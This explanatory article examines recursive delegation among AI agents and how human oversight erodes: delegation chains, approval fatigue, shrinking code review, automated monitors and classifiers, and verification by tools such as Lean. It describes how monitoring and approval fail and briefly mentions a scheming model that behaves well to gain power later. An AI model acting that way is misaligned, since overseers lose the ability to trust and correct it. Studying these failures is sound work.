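# Recursive delegation to AI systems and the loss of human ability to judge their work

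## What is recursive delegation to AI systems?

Recursive delegation is the practice of giving a task to an AI system that may hand parts of it, including the checking, to further AI systems. For example, a person might ask for a market study or a change to a company's software. One AI system divides the request into parts, starts other AI systems to work on them, and perhaps starts others to check the results. It then returns the finished product with a short account of it. The parties that pass the task down and pass results and reports back up form a delegation chain. The person or institution that sets the task and gives the final approval is at the top of the chain.

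Generating work means producing it, while approving work means deciding whether to accept what another party produced. Editors, judges and senior engineers have always approved a good deal of work they did not generate, but most of them spent years generating first. The worry about recursive delegation is that good approval may depend on that experience, so people who hand over the work slowly lose the ability to judge it. A society could then lose oversight capacity, which is its combined ability to notice, understand and correct what its AI systems do wrong.

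In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind treat delegation as both dividing up a task and transferring authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. A person delegates in this sense by telling an AI agent (a system that takes many steps on its own, such as searching, running code or sending messages) to find and book a venue, because the agent chooses and spends money on their behalf. Sorting a column in a spreadsheet transfers no such authority, so it does not count. Authority is easier to pass down a chain of agents than responsibility, since in law some human usually still has to answer for what the agents did.

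### Three senses of "recursive"

Writers on AI use the term for three arrangements. In the simplest, AI systems hand out subtasks. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent whose assignment is to find and assign subtasks, "effectively delegating the act of delegation itself". Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to work this way in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. Their agent writes short programs and can use a command that starts a new copy of the same model with a goal the agent chooses. Each copy can use the same command, so the task grows into a tree with the original request at its root. Each copy also starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take in at once), so the tree as a whole can process material too long for any single copy. The trained agents delegated up to 10 levels deep.

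Commercial products have a more limited version. *MS-Eval* (2026) lists the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among those in which a main agent splits a task and passes the pieces to subagents. Subagents in Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, became able to start their own subagents in the week of June 8–12, 2026, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026). The product's documentation, *Create custom subagents*, gives default limits of three layers below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once, with no limit on the total over a session.

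AI systems also check other AI systems. The same documentation mentions a reviewer subagent that sends out a verifier for each of its findings, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests that an independent subagent look for missed cases before a programmer commits code. Checking of this kind goes on in training too. Gandhi and colleagues scored each agent in the tree by the formula

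R = s + λ·c,

where s is the agent's success at its own task (from 0 to 1), c is the average success of the agents it directly started, and λ is the weight on delegating well. For an exercise on very long transcripts they had no exact test of whether a sub-agent had succeeded, so they let another model, GPT-5-mini, decide, and set λ to 0.4. An agent that fully succeeded while half its helpers failed in the judge's eyes would score 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The model learned what counts as good delegation partly from another model's opinion.

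When one AI agent checks another's work, the check is more useful the more the two agents differ. In Claude Code, a nested subagent runs by default on the same model as the agent that started it. A second copy with a fresh context may well catch a slip the first made through distraction, but it is less likely to catch a mistake caused by a gap in the model's knowledge. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says more generally that agents that monitor other agents run the same risks as the agents they monitor.

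In the remaining arrangement, which people call "recursive self-improvement", AI systems build their successors. The blog post *The Judgment Problem* summarises an essay by Anthropic, *When AI Builds Itself*, as arguing that AI systems may soon design and train the next generation with little human direction, though the blogger at first doubted the timeline. Recursive delegation does not require this. But a laboratory can delegate building a successor like any other task, and while a fault missed at approval in a market study spoils that study, a fault missed in a new model may affect everything the model later does or checks.

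### Who checks whom in a chain

Suppose agent A passes a task to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C. Tomašev and colleagues describe who would verify what in this chain (A→B→C). A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C. When C finishes, B checks C's part, builds it into its own work, and sends the whole to A with a signed statement about C. In their example, the statement reports a quality score of 0.87 and the use of five GPU-hours. A checks B's own work, then the signed statement that C's part passed B's inspection. A never examines C's work separately and instead monitors "B's ability to monitor C".

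The arrangement has ordinary commercial reasons: B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client, C's material may be confidential, and the parties may use incompatible monitoring systems. Liability follows the same links, so if C's mistake costs A money, A holds B liable under their agreement and B seeks to recover the loss from C. B cannot excuse itself by blaming C, which gives B (or whoever is responsible for B) a reason to check C properly.

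The weak point is B's ability to check the work. A digital signature can show who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether 0.87 was the right score. Tomašev and colleagues want a trusted third party to certify B's monitoring, which helps if that party can tell good monitoring from bad. Their liability process, which covers disputes and compensation, also starts only once someone notices a problem, because a task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period.

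They concede that it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect the human who first delegated the task to audit an agent many steps down. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Current practice falls well short of this. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production system can identify who authorised the final action once one agent has delegated to a second and the second to a third.

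### The zone of indifference

Errors can arise in a delegation chain even when every agent is competent and well-intentioned. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a zone of indifference from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. For current AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with any request that does not violate a hard rule. In a long chain, this lets a small misreading pass from one agent to the next. For example, a charity might ask AI agent A for a list of donors likely to give again. A asks agent B for people with the means to give, B asks agent C for people who have recently come into money, and C starts searching death notices for heirs. Each instruction is a passable interpretation of the one before it, but nobody at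 the charity would have approved the last.

Human overseers also have a zone of indifference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another to keep an agent running and stop paying close attention to what they approve. This "approval fatigue" is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

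Tomašev and colleagues propose adding friction, with agents that stop to query ambiguous instructions and interfaces that make reviewers give reasons. They also warn that reviewers who face too many queries fall back on approving by habit. The friction therefore has to be selective, letting routine cases through and halting uncertain ones. This requires systems that recognise their own uncertainty, but according to the same paper, current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong.

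### Span of control and the arithmetic of reading

Span of control is a management term for the number of workers one person can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to AI, asking how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They offer no figure, and a general one would mean little because the span varies with the goal, the field and how much people will pay for reliability. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds that the speed and volume of agents' actions already strain accountability even when one human oversees one agent. The strain becomes acute when one or a few people answer for many agents, especially when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify.

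Suppose an agent splits a request into ten parts and delegates each to another agent, which splits its part into ten again. If each of the 100 final outputs is 2,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 13 hours to read all 200,000 words once. That pace is realistic. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated average silent reading speed in English at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. A 500-word summary of the same material would take two minutes to read. Another layer of tenfold splitting, which Claude Code's default depth would permit, would increase the reading time for the full outputs to about 133 hours, while the summary could stay the same length.

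A reviewer could read a random ten of the 100 outputs in 80 minutes. But if five of the 100 are faulty, the sample will miss all five about 58% of the time, and when it does include a faulty output, the reviewer still has to recognise it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sorting by risk instead, with automated rules for minor, reversible actions and human review for serious or novel ones.

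A more ambitious answer is what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. If nobody can verify a piece of work easily and precisely, the agent keeps splitting it until a software test or a formal proof can check every piece. Where that works, the human needs little judgement about the pieces. It suits code and mathematics better than open-ended research, which the same paper gives as an example of work that is hard to verify. Even if every piece passes its test, the pieces may not add up to what the person wanted, because the tests themselves may be the wrong ones.

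### Why the top of the chain may fail to judge

A person at the top of a chain of delegation may be unable to judge the work because they lack time, access or competence. These causes are easy to confuse because each leads to an approval that means little. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes largely formal unless the reviewer has suitable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical means to change what happens. Authority and practical means determine whether a judgement has any effect. Forming a judgement depends on evidence and time, and also on competence, which the list leaves out.

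Want of time is the reading problem above. An employer can relieve it, at a cost, with more reviewers or fewer agents.

A reviewer lacks access when the relevant facts never reach them. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, the coordinating agent receives a subagent's result but none of the reasoning behind it. The paper presents this as an advantage because it keeps the coordinator's context short. In interactive Claude Code sessions, the user by default receives only the top-level subagent's summary. The user can open a finished background subagent's transcript from a task list, where its entry stays for 30 seconds. Better records would help, but only up to a point. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, while an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters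 among hundreds.

A reviewer lacks competence if they have the full record and plenty of time but still cannot tell whether the work is sound. More staff and fuller logs do not solve this problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that supervision relies on an operator recognising when a system is working outside what it can do well, and that this gets harder as the system's behaviour shifts or its range of outputs widens. Researchers on scalable oversight are looking for methods that would let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided, but these methods still leave some decisions to a human.

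Competence also differs from time and access because delegation itself may erode it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. People who once had a skill may lose it through lack of use (deskilling), and people who start work after AI has taken over the tasks on which others learned may never gain it (non-acquisition). Tomašev and colleagues describe the end state as a human principal "able to delegate, but not accurately judge the outcome". These are claims about what could happen, and the strength of the evidence for them is a separate question.

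### Measuring the ability to judge

Discriminative competence is the ability to tell sound work from faulty work. Describing it requires both a hit rate, the share of faulty items a reviewer rejects, and a false-alarm rate, the share of sound items the reviewer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. A reviewer whose two rates are equal has no discriminative competence, because they are as likely to reject a sound item as a faulty one.

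In this example, a reviewer checks 1,000 items, 50 of which are faulty. The false-alarm rate is fixed at 2%, so the reviewer wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 sound items. The table compares a good reviewer, the same reviewer after their hit rate has halved, and one who rejects 2% of items at random.

| Hit rate | Faulty items rejected | Faulty items approved | All items approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
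| 80% | 40 | 10 | 941 | 94.1% |
| 40% | 20 | 30 | 961 | 96.1% |
| 2% | 1 | 49 | 980 | 98.0% |

When the hit rate falls from 80% to 40%, three times as many faults get through, yet the approval rate moves by only two percentage points. The reason is plain from the formula. If p is the share of faulty items, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [p·h + (1 − p)·f].

A change in the hit rate, h, changes the approval rate in proportion to p, the share of items that are faulty. If one item in 20 is faulty, a 40-point fall in the hit rate raises the approval rate by 40 × 0.05 = 2 points. If one in 200 is faulty, it raises the approval rate by only 0.2 points. As the AI systems improve, it therefore becomes harder to tell from the approval record that their reviewer has got worse.

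The record is also ambiguous, because the approval rate would have risen to 96.1% if the reviewer had stayed at 80% while the AI systems cut their faults from 50 per 1,000 to about 24. A manager who sees the rate rise gradually will probably prefer that explanation, and the rate alone can't rule it out.

To separate the two, someone has to know in advance which items are faulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad outputs to those awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. With 50 planted faults, the decline in the table would be a drop from about 40 catches to about 20, which is hard to overlook. The method measures the hit rate only for kinds of fault that somebody already knows how to make and recognise.

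## How far have people moved from doing the work to approving it?

The shift has gone furthest in software. AI systems now write most of the new code at several AI companies, and code review data suggest that people examine a shrinking share of what AI produces. Figures for other professions are scarcer and rougher. Much of the evidence comes from companies measuring their own products, and nearly all of it measures how often people check AI's work rather than how many faults they find.

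### From author to setter of policy

Suppose a social scientist wants to know whether a training scheme raised wages. She can hand over the analysis in stages.

| Role | What she does | What she still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the analysis herself | The raw data, every line of code, and the options she tried and dropped |
| Editor | Corrects a draft that an AI system wrote | Every line, but not the options the system dropped |
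| Approver | Accepts or rejects a finished analysis | The results, a summary, and whatever else she chooses to open |
| Setter of policy | Writes rules for which analyses may go ahead without her | Totals, and the cases that the rules send to her |

With each stage, she misses more of what she would have noticed without looking for it. If a tenth of the wage records are blank, an author notices while writing the code, but an approver finds out only if the summary mentions it or she thinks to ask. Approving is also harder than it looks. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person who approves an agent's actions has to assess each one as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's plan and past actions.

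The same person may hold several of these roles in one day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who leaves three or four coding sessions running in parallel and checks in when he needs to. But he approves each piece of work that involves other teams, such as the reviews Claude writes on his behalf.

### More code, and less of it reviewed

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines that reached production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its method for attributing code to Claude has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated by other software. OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate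 Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

These shares don't show whether anyone read the code. Anthropic says an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. The company quotes an anonymous employee who had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

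The fullest record of what happens to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a package of proposed code changes that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it merges. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company's own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

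Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half continued to get an approval with no comment.

The percentages don't show how much the volume of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 89 had a human reviewer and 11 had none. By the end there were about 310, of which roughly 210 had a human reviewer and 100 had none, assuming that the percentages and the volumes cover the same months. Pull requests with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more than before, but the number of pull requests with no human reviewer grew about ninefold.

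The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to undo more of the AI-written code if it had been breaking the product every week.

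Steady merge and revert rates are weak evidence about the quality of review. A steady merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient or a machine has replaced them. The revert rate is a better measure, but someone has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and a team that looks at less of its code may notice fewer faults. He et al. add that neither rate captures defects that stay in place, outages, or code that becomes hard to maintain. The rates could be flat because automated reviewers made up for the missing human ones, because the AI systems improved while review got worse, or because the damage takes longer than two years to surface.

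### Volume, or special trust in AI?

Reviewers at this company do not seem to have given code less scrutiny because AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The drop in review coverage looks more like a result of the volume of code.

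Bodkin and colleagues found something similar in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters to June 2026, across 224 organisations. In ordinary accounts, human reviewers looked at about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable use of AI, much as before. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about eight points lower, but this gap vanished when each contributor counted equally. What fell was the density of comments. Per thousand lines of code, human comments dropped to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the rest. (Some of "the rest" was surely AI-assisted as well, since the researchers could find only AI use that left a trace.)

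The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to merge 300 or more pull requests in a quarter. Human reviewers looked at about half of such accounts' submissions in early 2024 and under 30% by 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40%. These accounts come closest to one person setting policy for a large automated stream of work.

Two other studies of open-source projects measured review differently. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments, on average, than human ones, though they also merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI system closed without any explicit review. Both findings can be true, because a few long discussions raise the average number of comments even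 if most pull requests get none. The share of pull requests that get reviewed is therefore a better guide than the average number of comments to how much work goes through without anyone looking at it.

### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, as Engadget's *Anthropic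 says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* also notes.

The index is based on Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. If the models misjudged who did the work, the exact figure would be wrong, but such errors alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Bodkin and colleagues make the more basic objection that a person can supervise and approve a task at this level without understanding the result. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Another, who posts as "roon", says that researchers there have no choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first produced.

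OpenAI announced in the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, so people at OpenAI were evidently still watching longer tasks closely enough to step in. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention rate does not distinguish a researcher who read the code and found the flaw from one who saw that the output was wrong and told the agent to try again. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year.

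People have already moved from approving some of this work to setting policy for it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a list of steps in adopting AI, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. He places Anthropic on the third step, where people manage by exception, and says it is pushing toward the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The automated system's ranking determined which transcripts those reviewers saw.

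### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Until recently, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that these repeated requests lead to approval fatigue. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of them a day, usually in the middle of other work. Reading each one delays that work and seldom reveals a problem, because nearly all the commands are harmless. Approving without reading almost always turns out fine, and the rare mistake may not show until much later.

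Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are fatigued, since an attentive user would also approve many harmless commands.

In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject. If the testers rejected harmless commands at about that 3% rate, they had almost no ability left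 by that stage to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so I would not treat 13.6% as a general hit rate for programmers. Developers protecting their own files may well do better. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as easily, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into permitted and blocked) takes over the approvals. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans from August 14. On October 22 it said the same default would reach most other Claude apps the following week. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053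 dangerous commands, or 89%. The article gives no false-alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers in that experiment, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Still, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very wide. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

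Many users had turned off some or all permission prompts before auto mode arrived. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

### What experienced users do instead

An earlier Anthropic study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to the summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. They seem to have stopped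 inspecting every step and started watching for signs of trouble. Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing a default they never liked. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands, so people can push back when a decision is large enough to be worth reading. Some rejected plans may have no fault, however, because a user may simply want something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who does that will catch a bad plan but miss a good plan that the agent carries out badly.

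### Outside software

Three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", such as writing reports or coding software, according to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). This figure measures only how companies assign work. A manager who delegates a whole report may still read every line of it.

Academic social scientists have moved less far. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, mostly to write code and edit prose, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code on their own. In the table's terms, most were still authors or editors.

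When other kinds of work are delivered as code, engineers can end up approving work they aren't able to judge, as a case at Adobe shows. The company's merchandising team manages pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries and more than 30 languages. Anthropic reports that AI agents there now build and verify the pages, and engineers review the finished pull requests. An engineer can check the code but is unlikely to read most of the languages, so for most of the wording they have to rely on the agents' own verification or on a colleague.

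### Better systems or less attention?

Fewer checks may be a sensible response to better systems. A check is worth making, roughly, when

p·h·L > c,

where p and h are again the share of faulty items and the reviewer's hit rate, L is the loss if a fault gets through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a review takes $20 of someone's time, the reviewer catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault costs $2,000. If 5% of items are faulty, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80 and is well worth making. If the AI systems improve until only 1% are faulty, it saves $16, and the reviewer should stop. Nobody has become careless in this example.

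But by the same formula, checking also stops being worthwhile when the reviewer gets worse. If 5% of items are faulty and the reviewer catches only 10% of those faults, the check saves $10, which is again less than the $20 it costs. A company could be right to drop human review with the reviewers it has, even if the underlying problem is that they are tired or have lost the skill. So a decision to check less is not evidence that the systems have improved.

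Where people still check is more informative. Someone who skips checks sensibly will still check wherever a fault would be costly. If a fault would lose $200,000, even a 1% chance of one justifies the $20 check many times over. The rejected plans, the interruptions by experienced users and Kai's exception for other teams' work all fit this pattern. Switching off permission checks for a whole session does not, unless the agent is working somewhere it can do no harm. Neither does the experiment in which testers approved plainly dangerous commands. They could have seen the danger in the fifty-first prompt by glancing at the text, even though fifty harmless prompts had given them some reason to expect another.

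Planting faults of differing severity could help to settle the matter, since a company could see whether reviewers still catch the same share of serious ones as they make fewer checks. It could also have rested experts re-examine a random sample of approved work, which would find kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a developer sorts the defects it has discovered by severity and time to discovery, then asks how much human and automated review each had received. Another test is to watch how reviewers respond when a system gets worse, for instance after a faulty update. Those who had cut back because the system was reliable should start checking more, while those who had merely stopped looking would probably carry on approving.

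## Can people judge work they could not have done themselves?

People can often judge work they could not have done themselves, mostly when they can rely partly on something other than their own expertise, such as a computer proof checker, an experiment, or whether a product visibly works. Otherwise, they need much of the knowledge that went into making the work. AI systems can help people judge work they don't know enough to judge alone, and have done so in some experiments, but people still have to be competent at whatever decisions the method leaves to them.

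### When checking is easier than making

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people several minutes. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds, and someone with no idea how to find factors can do it. A sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. People could hand over all work of this kind to AI systems for decades and still be able to judge it, because they can check an answer without knowing how to find it.

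Proofs in research mathematics are much longer, and a good reader can miss a subtle mistake. But a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow mechanically from earlier ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI-generated results on long-standing open problems. All ten came with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

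OpenAI's next release was far larger and less thoroughly checked. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 main results lack one. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken the central argument of one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Lean would have rejected a proof containing that error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

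Experts have to read whatever Lean has not checked. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to turn out correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The same article mentions a mathematician who could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. These readers do research in the fields concerned, so they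 are far more competent to judge the work than most people at the top of a delegation chain will be.

Lean certifies a statement as written, noze explains, but a person still has to decide whether it is the statement anyone meant. Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and by mistake writes a definition of "prime" that admits every odd number. Any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), so Lean will accept a very short proof. That proof is valid, but it does not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that mathematicians still need to assess the assumptions and the significance. But reading a statement and its definitions takes much less work than following a 50-page proof, so formal checking greatly reduces what the human judge has to know.

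### The buyer who cannot tell

Most alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has no equivalent of Lean. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) argues that people who do not understand the subject cannot hand it to an AI system and expect good results. He describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent, and does not know enough to see that the request makes no sense. He expects people who outsource intellectual work they could not do themselves to end up in roughly her position, with their own ignorance limiting the work more than any weakness in the expert.

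People who can't do a kind of work also have trouble choosing an expert to do it. The programmer and investor Paul Graham observes that someone without taste cannot pick a good designer from a portfolio, and that awards mostly follow fashion. People who rate an AI system's answers during training have the same problem, because they can reward expert thinking only if they can tell it from a confident imitation. Buyers may also never discover that the work has failed, in which case they can't learn from trial and error.

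In his main example, a boss asks a language model whether they will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss concludes that the model is not trying to deceive anyone, so they can trust the answer. But a model that is only predicting text may not have assessed the plan. He guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. Better interfaces could prevent some of them, if the designer already knows which mistakes to prevent. His main advice is that buyers learn more about the subject themselves, because he thinks even partial knowledge helps and the benefit grows as they learn more.

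In the comments under the post, Jonathan Paulson objects that the argument proves far too much, since most white-collar work consists of thinking done for somebody else, and Tim Cook could not design an iPhone. johnswentworth answers that successful buyers usually could have done each piece themselves, only want to look as if the job has been done, or are buying a fairly standard product whose makers monitor one another. In medicine, for example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

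Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, says a buyer without expertise can succeed when they can easily verify the result, they offer a credible reward, and somebody is capable of the work. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, because nobody then had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. A non-expert can therefore outsource any achievable project that they can divide into parts whose results they can easily verify. Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, which is based on the same idea.

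The two end up with fairly similar views. DirectedEvolution agrees that alignment as a whole lacks a reliable test, but thinks AI systems could already do parts of the work, such as suggesting solutions and finding flaws in them. DirectedEvolution also suggests that people could at least verify plans for verification. johnswentworth replies that the client in the sketch would be no better at judging a plan for checking perpendicular lines than at judging the lines, and that she would do better to try drawing them herself.

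The reply holds for work whose faults show up in use. johnswentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for an app to keep track of his customers and could see that it was slow and full of bugs. Using the app would not have shown him a security hole, which may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it. A buyer's need for expertise depends less on how difficult the work was than on whether the buyer can see its faults before they do much harm.

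### Research that experiments can test

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares how people evaluate different kinds of research. The easiest kind to evaluate, which he calls "number go up", tries to improve a clear measure, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Most biology and physics has no single measure like this, so people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Scientists have still made steady progress and reached a good deal of agreement, which Carlsmith attributes to constant experimental testing and to formal methods such as mathematics. Philosophy and futurism mostly lack both. People evaluate this "conceptual research" by thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of agreeing on the answers.

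Carlsmith considers much of alignment research to be ordinary empirical science. For example, researchers can measure whether a training method makes today's models deceive people less often. They have no such test for arguments about how a far more capable system would behave once it no longer needed human approval, because nobody has built such a system. He therefore proposes that AI systems first do large amounts of the testable research, including research on how to evaluate the rest. This order seems sensible, but people would have to judge the testable research well, because mistakes there would carry over into the methods they use for everything else.

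People seldom judge work from its content alone. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it, which Carlsmith calls evaluating the process rather than the output. The two kinds of evaluation support each other. An employer's code review might catch an honest programmer's mistakes but miss bugs that a dishonest one had hidden, so the employer also relies on knowing whether the programmer is honest. Employers have less evidence about whether an AI system is honest.

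Testing how a system generalises can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose people can check a model's answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. Developers could train the model only on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. Carlsmith points out that this fails if the model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately behaves well to gain power later. The test also depends on people being able to check level 2. If they lose that ability, the test has to use easier problems, and the results give weaker evidence about level 3.

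### Judges who had done the work

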